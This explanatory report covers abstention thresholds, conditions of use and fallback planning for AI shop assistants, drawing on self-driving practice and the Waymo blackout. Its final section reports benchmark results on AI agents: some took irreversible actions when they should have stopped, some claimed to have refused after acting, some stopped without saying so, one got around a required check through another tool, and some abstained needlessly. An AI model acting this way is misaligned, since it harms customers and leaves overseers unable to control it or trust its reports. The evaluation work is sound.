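| What changes | Repair that helped | What it needs | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | The stricter of two certified thresholds | Graded answers on stand-in topics | Lower coverage and some missed targets |
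| New topic | Weighting similar questions | Ungraded questions from the topic | Larger answer sets and no full guarantee |
| Mix of cases | Watching the mix of answers, then using a stricter threshold | A record of the usual mix | A delay and some false alarms |
| More false claims in drafts | Recalibrating with as many false claims | A good estimate of their share | More empty answers |
| Agents agreeing on a wrong answer | Recalibrating with the agents present | Graded answers under the same pressure | Very few decisions without a person |

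No repair in these studies dealt reliably with a missing right option.

No method can guarantee a useful system under every unseen change. Suppose the shop has never graded an answer about air conditioners. From what it knows, 95% of the assistant's confident answers about them could be right, or 95% could be wrong. The questions, answers and confidence scores would be the same in both cases, so any threshold would let through the same answers. The only rule that keeps errors below 10% in both cases is to decline all those questions.

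Declining everything unfamiliar isn't a complete solution either, because it wouldn't catch errors from an outdated price list.

The shop can get a guarantee for air conditioners once it starts grading answers about them, which may not take long. If it tests one threshold and the first 22 answers above it are all correct, it can certify an error rate of at most 10% with δ at 10%. If one answer is wrong, it needs 38 answers in total. The shop has to choose the number of answers before it starts, because stopping whenever the results look good would invalidate the guarantee.

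## Defining the conditions of use and the fallback

Test results apply only to the conditions of the test, so a developer has to write those conditions down and decide what the system does outside them. Makers of self-driving cars already do this. Their method carries over to language models fairly well, except that a change in conditions can be harder to detect. A car can usually sense rain, but nothing in a customer's question shows that the price list is out of date. The fallback also needs limits, because if a cautious assistant sends staff more questions than they can handle, the backlog becomes the system's new weak point.

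### How self-driving cars do it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a vehicle should be able to drive itself, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when these conditions no longer hold, then either return control to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", such as parking out of traffic. The maker may have to narrow the conditions if it can't show that the vehicle is safe in them.

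In June 2026 the UN adopted a global regulation for automated driving, which countries still have to write into their own law. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, manufacturers must describe the geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. The draft requires them to argue from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, rather than meet a pass mark. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also keep monitoring performance after deployment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has separate requirements for driving at the boundaries of the ODD, where a test on typical roads might reveal little.

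The fallback can have its own ODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a car that drives itself in sunshine and is taken over by a remote operator in rain. If it snows, the car can still bring itself to a safe stop. Similarly, a shop's assistant could handle kettles and toasters, while staff also handle air conditioners. For anything that neither can handle, the shop still needs a safe reply, such as the manufacturer's phone number.

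### From cars to language models

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the ODD to AI systems in general. Aviation regulators approve particular aircraft designs rather than "generic" vehicles, and Khlaaf argues that, similarly, nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Each intended use needs its own risk assessment, which covers five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could enter, legally protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets.

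*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the ODD to agents built on language models. It adds permissions and social rules, such as privacy, to the physical conditions. Outside the domain, none of the later safety guarantees holds. Inside it, a separate "autonomy envelope" sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot must visit three rooms. The system blocks the visit to one room because it is closed for a clinical procedure. A dim corridor remains inside the domain, but the robot must stay below a set speed there.

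Both papers argue for a design, but neither tests whether written limits reduce failures. An assistant may also misjudge whether a question is about a listed product, and only the shop can check whether a supplier has changed the model.

### What to write down

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) contains the closest published checklist of what operators should specify, including permitted actions, model and tool versions, human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. An assistant that can abstain also needs an error target and a minimum coverage.

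Suppose a larger retailer runs a similar assistant. It receives 10,000 questions a day, and its staff can answer 1,500 of them. Its envelope might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users and topics | Customers asking in English about kettles and toasters now on sale |
| Mix of questions | At most one answer in six concerns a fault |
| Excluded cases | Air conditioners, electrical repairs and injuries |
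| Evidence sources | Current manuals and price list, each with an end date |
| Permitted actions | Answer questions, but not issue refunds |
| Versions | The tested model, prompt, search settings and threshold |
| Error target | At most 5% of answers wrong |
| Minimum coverage | 85% |
| Shifts tested | Typos, rewordings, a product type left out of tuning, missing and outdated documents |
| Fallback | Staff who can take 1,500 questions a day |
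| Monitoring signals | Share withheld, mix of topics, length of the queue, and graded answers checked against the tills |
| Events that force a retest | A new model, prompt, product type or document source, or a signal outside its limit |

Two of these limits can be calculated. At the shop's earlier error rates of 2% on routine matters and 20% on faults, the overall rate is 2% + 18% × f, where f is the share of answers about faults. It reaches 5% when f is one in six. The minimum coverage depends on how many questions the staff can take. If they can take 1,500 of 10,000 questions a day, the assistant has to answer the other 8,500, or 85%. If the total rose to 15,000 and the staff could still take only 1,500, it would have to answer 90%.

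The mix of questions affects some models' reliability more than others'. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated reliability on reasoning while varying the balance between two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o's estimate changed a lot because the model was much better at one set than the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was more stable. A retailer whose model performs unevenly therefore needs tighter limits on the topics it covers.

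The entries in the conditions of use should come from tests of the whole system. Air conditioners stay on the excluded list until graded answers justify including them. A certified threshold can support the error target, but it doesn't show that anyone is available to take the questions the system leaves unanswered.

### When the queue fails first

On a normal day, the retailer's assistant withholds answers to 10% of questions, and staff answer all of those. Then a product recall brings in many unfamiliar questions. The threshold works as intended, and the assistant withholds answers to 40%.

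| | Normal day | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Questions received | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Answered by the assistant | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers | 342 | 228 |
| Selective risk | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Passed to staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Answered by staff | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Left over at the end of the day | 0 | 2,500 |

The error target still holds, and the number of wrong answers has fallen. But if nobody gives up, 12,500 customers are waiting after five days, which is more than eight days of work for the staff. The backlog may be worse than that, since unfamiliar questions probably take longer to answer. If each takes 50% longer, staff can answer only 1,000 a day.

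Lowering the threshold may not solve this. The assistant would have to answer 2,500 more questions a day to clear the queue's excess. It could get at most 197 of those wrong, or about 8%, and still meet the 5% target. If it got 30% of them wrong, its overall error rate would be 11.5%. The retailer would then have to choose between more errors, longer waits and more staff.

Waits also grow before the staff reach full capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals and handling times, the average number of questions waiting or in progress is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. If the server can handle 1,500 questions a day, that average is 2 when 1,000 arrive each day, 9 when 1,350 arrive and 19 when 1,425 arrive. A team of several people would have different numbers but a similar curve. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025)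 describes the same danger in hospitals, where a small change in arrivals or in how ill patients are can make queues grow rapidly.

A fix that protects accuracy can easily overload the fallback. For example, Hu and Su's recalibration against misleading agents would have left people to decide nearly every question.

### The San Francisco blackout

The fallback for Waymo's self-driving taxis was overloaded on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the reply.

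According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some lights had failed by noon, but the cars ran for hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m. its 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of them. In more than 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

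Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had been effective in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software mostly worked. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

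The surge also delayed answers on a second fallback, Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. City staff called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. San Francisco's filing lists three events in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response.

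A company that plans for average demand can miss this risk, because a common cause makes many systems request help at once. A recall would create the same problem for the retailer, although waiting customers don't block a street. Waymo's remedies would suit the retailer too. Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a blackout area so that cars have more context and send fewer requests. The retailer could add an approved recall notice to the assistant's documents, which might answer thousands of nearly identical questions.

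### Alarms and the people behind them

Dai and colleagues recommend linking each warning signal to a threshold, an action and a person with authority to take it. For example, the retailer might alert a manager when the assistant withholds 12% of questions in an hour. At 15%, it might add staff and switch routine questions to a recorded answer. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms, and Dai and colleagues include the reviewers' workload in that trade-off. Their paper is conceptual, so the retailer would have to choose thresholds using its own records.

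The records should also show why each fallback happened. The production assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) separates infrastructure failures, such as a timeout, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams have to fix them. If the retailer counted both as "withheld", a broken search tool could be mistaken for a change in customers' questions.

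Adding a person doesn't in itself make a decision safer. Khlaaf distinguishes several roles, from correcting errors to being a "warm body", present mainly so that the process includes a human. A reviewer who has to correct errors needs the evidence and enough time to check it. The blackout shows what can happen when requests outnumber the people answering them, but not how well reviewers judge when they are hurried. The retailer could measure reviewers' judgment by mixing questions with known answers into the queue on quiet and busy days.

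### Choosing a fallback

A person isn't always the best fallback. The right one depends on why the assistant is unsure.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | A customer who can wait or look elsewhere | The customer gets no help |
| Ask a question | A missing detail that the customer knows | The assistant guesses instead, or asks when the customer can't help |
| Search | A current document that contains the answer | A related or outdated page leads to a confident error |
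| Give a partial or hedged answer | A useful confidence signal and a customer who can check | Confident errors carry no warning, or every answer carries one |
| Pass to a person | Trained staff with time, and a record of the conversation | The queue grows, or staff don't know either |

The assistant needs to ask a follow-up question when a request is unclear, search when a product is new, and perhaps hedge when it only partly recalls a descaling interval. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases, so the assistant also needs a way to identify what is missing.

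Trying follow-up questions and searches first can keep staff from being overwhelmed. After the recall, the assistant declines to answer 4,000 questions and staff can take 1,500, so the queue stops growing if these fallbacks resolve the other 2,500, or 62.5% of the total. The new answers must still meet the error target, because replacing abstentions with poor answers only hides the failure. This plan is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence, since the studies behind the table tested individual fallbacks, mostly on different questions, and didn't compare all five.

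### Agents that have already started

An agent may have no safe way to stop halfway through a task. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent to exchange a kettle for a toaster. The agent cancels the kettle order and then finds that the toaster is out of stock. If it abstains at that point, the customer has neither item.

*AgentAbstain*, the paired test by Liu and colleagues, has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the environment, and in one task that detail gives the agent a reason to stop. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. To pass the task with a reason to stop, the agent has to refuse openly or ask for clarification. For tasks that change something, the scoring also checks the log of actions, so an agent that refuses after making a bank transfer fails.

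| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should stop | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The first two models have almost the same combined score but would need different fallbacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often carries on when it should stop, while Claude Opus 4.7 more often fails to complete tasks it should. On average, agents failed 19.4% of the tasks they should have completed. This is an upper limit on needless abstention, because some of those failures came from using tools badly.

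When the agents should have stopped, they went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs, and in another 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refused. The total wrongful action rate was about 22%, counting unjustified reports as well as actions that changed something. In 17.8% of runs, the agent stopped without saying so. That does no direct harm in the test, but in a real service nobody would know to take over.

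Models were also unreliable at asking for missing details. The average model got both tasks right in 51% of pairs where the request might lack a necessary detail and 39% of pairs where it might be ambiguous. The models date from before June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The agents were no better at stopping when their actions would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

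One precaution is to make every check before the first action that is hard to undo. The retailer's agent should reserve the toaster before it cancels the kettle. But in scenarios where the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool's output to the agent. The retailer should therefore have ordinary software block the cancellation until a reservation exists. The block must cover every tool that can cancel an order, because Claude Opus 4.7 got around one required check by using a different tool.

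The developer should also decide how the agent can stop safely at each step. Before the cancellation, it can stop and explain. Afterwards, it may need to restore the order or give a person a record of what it has done and what remains. Bensalem and colleagues would limit the number of steps between checkpoints, and a developer can place those checkpoints just before irreversible actions. *AgentAbstain* shows why these precautions are necessary but didn't test whether they work. The retailer can test them by making the toaster unavailable at each step and checking what the customer is left with.
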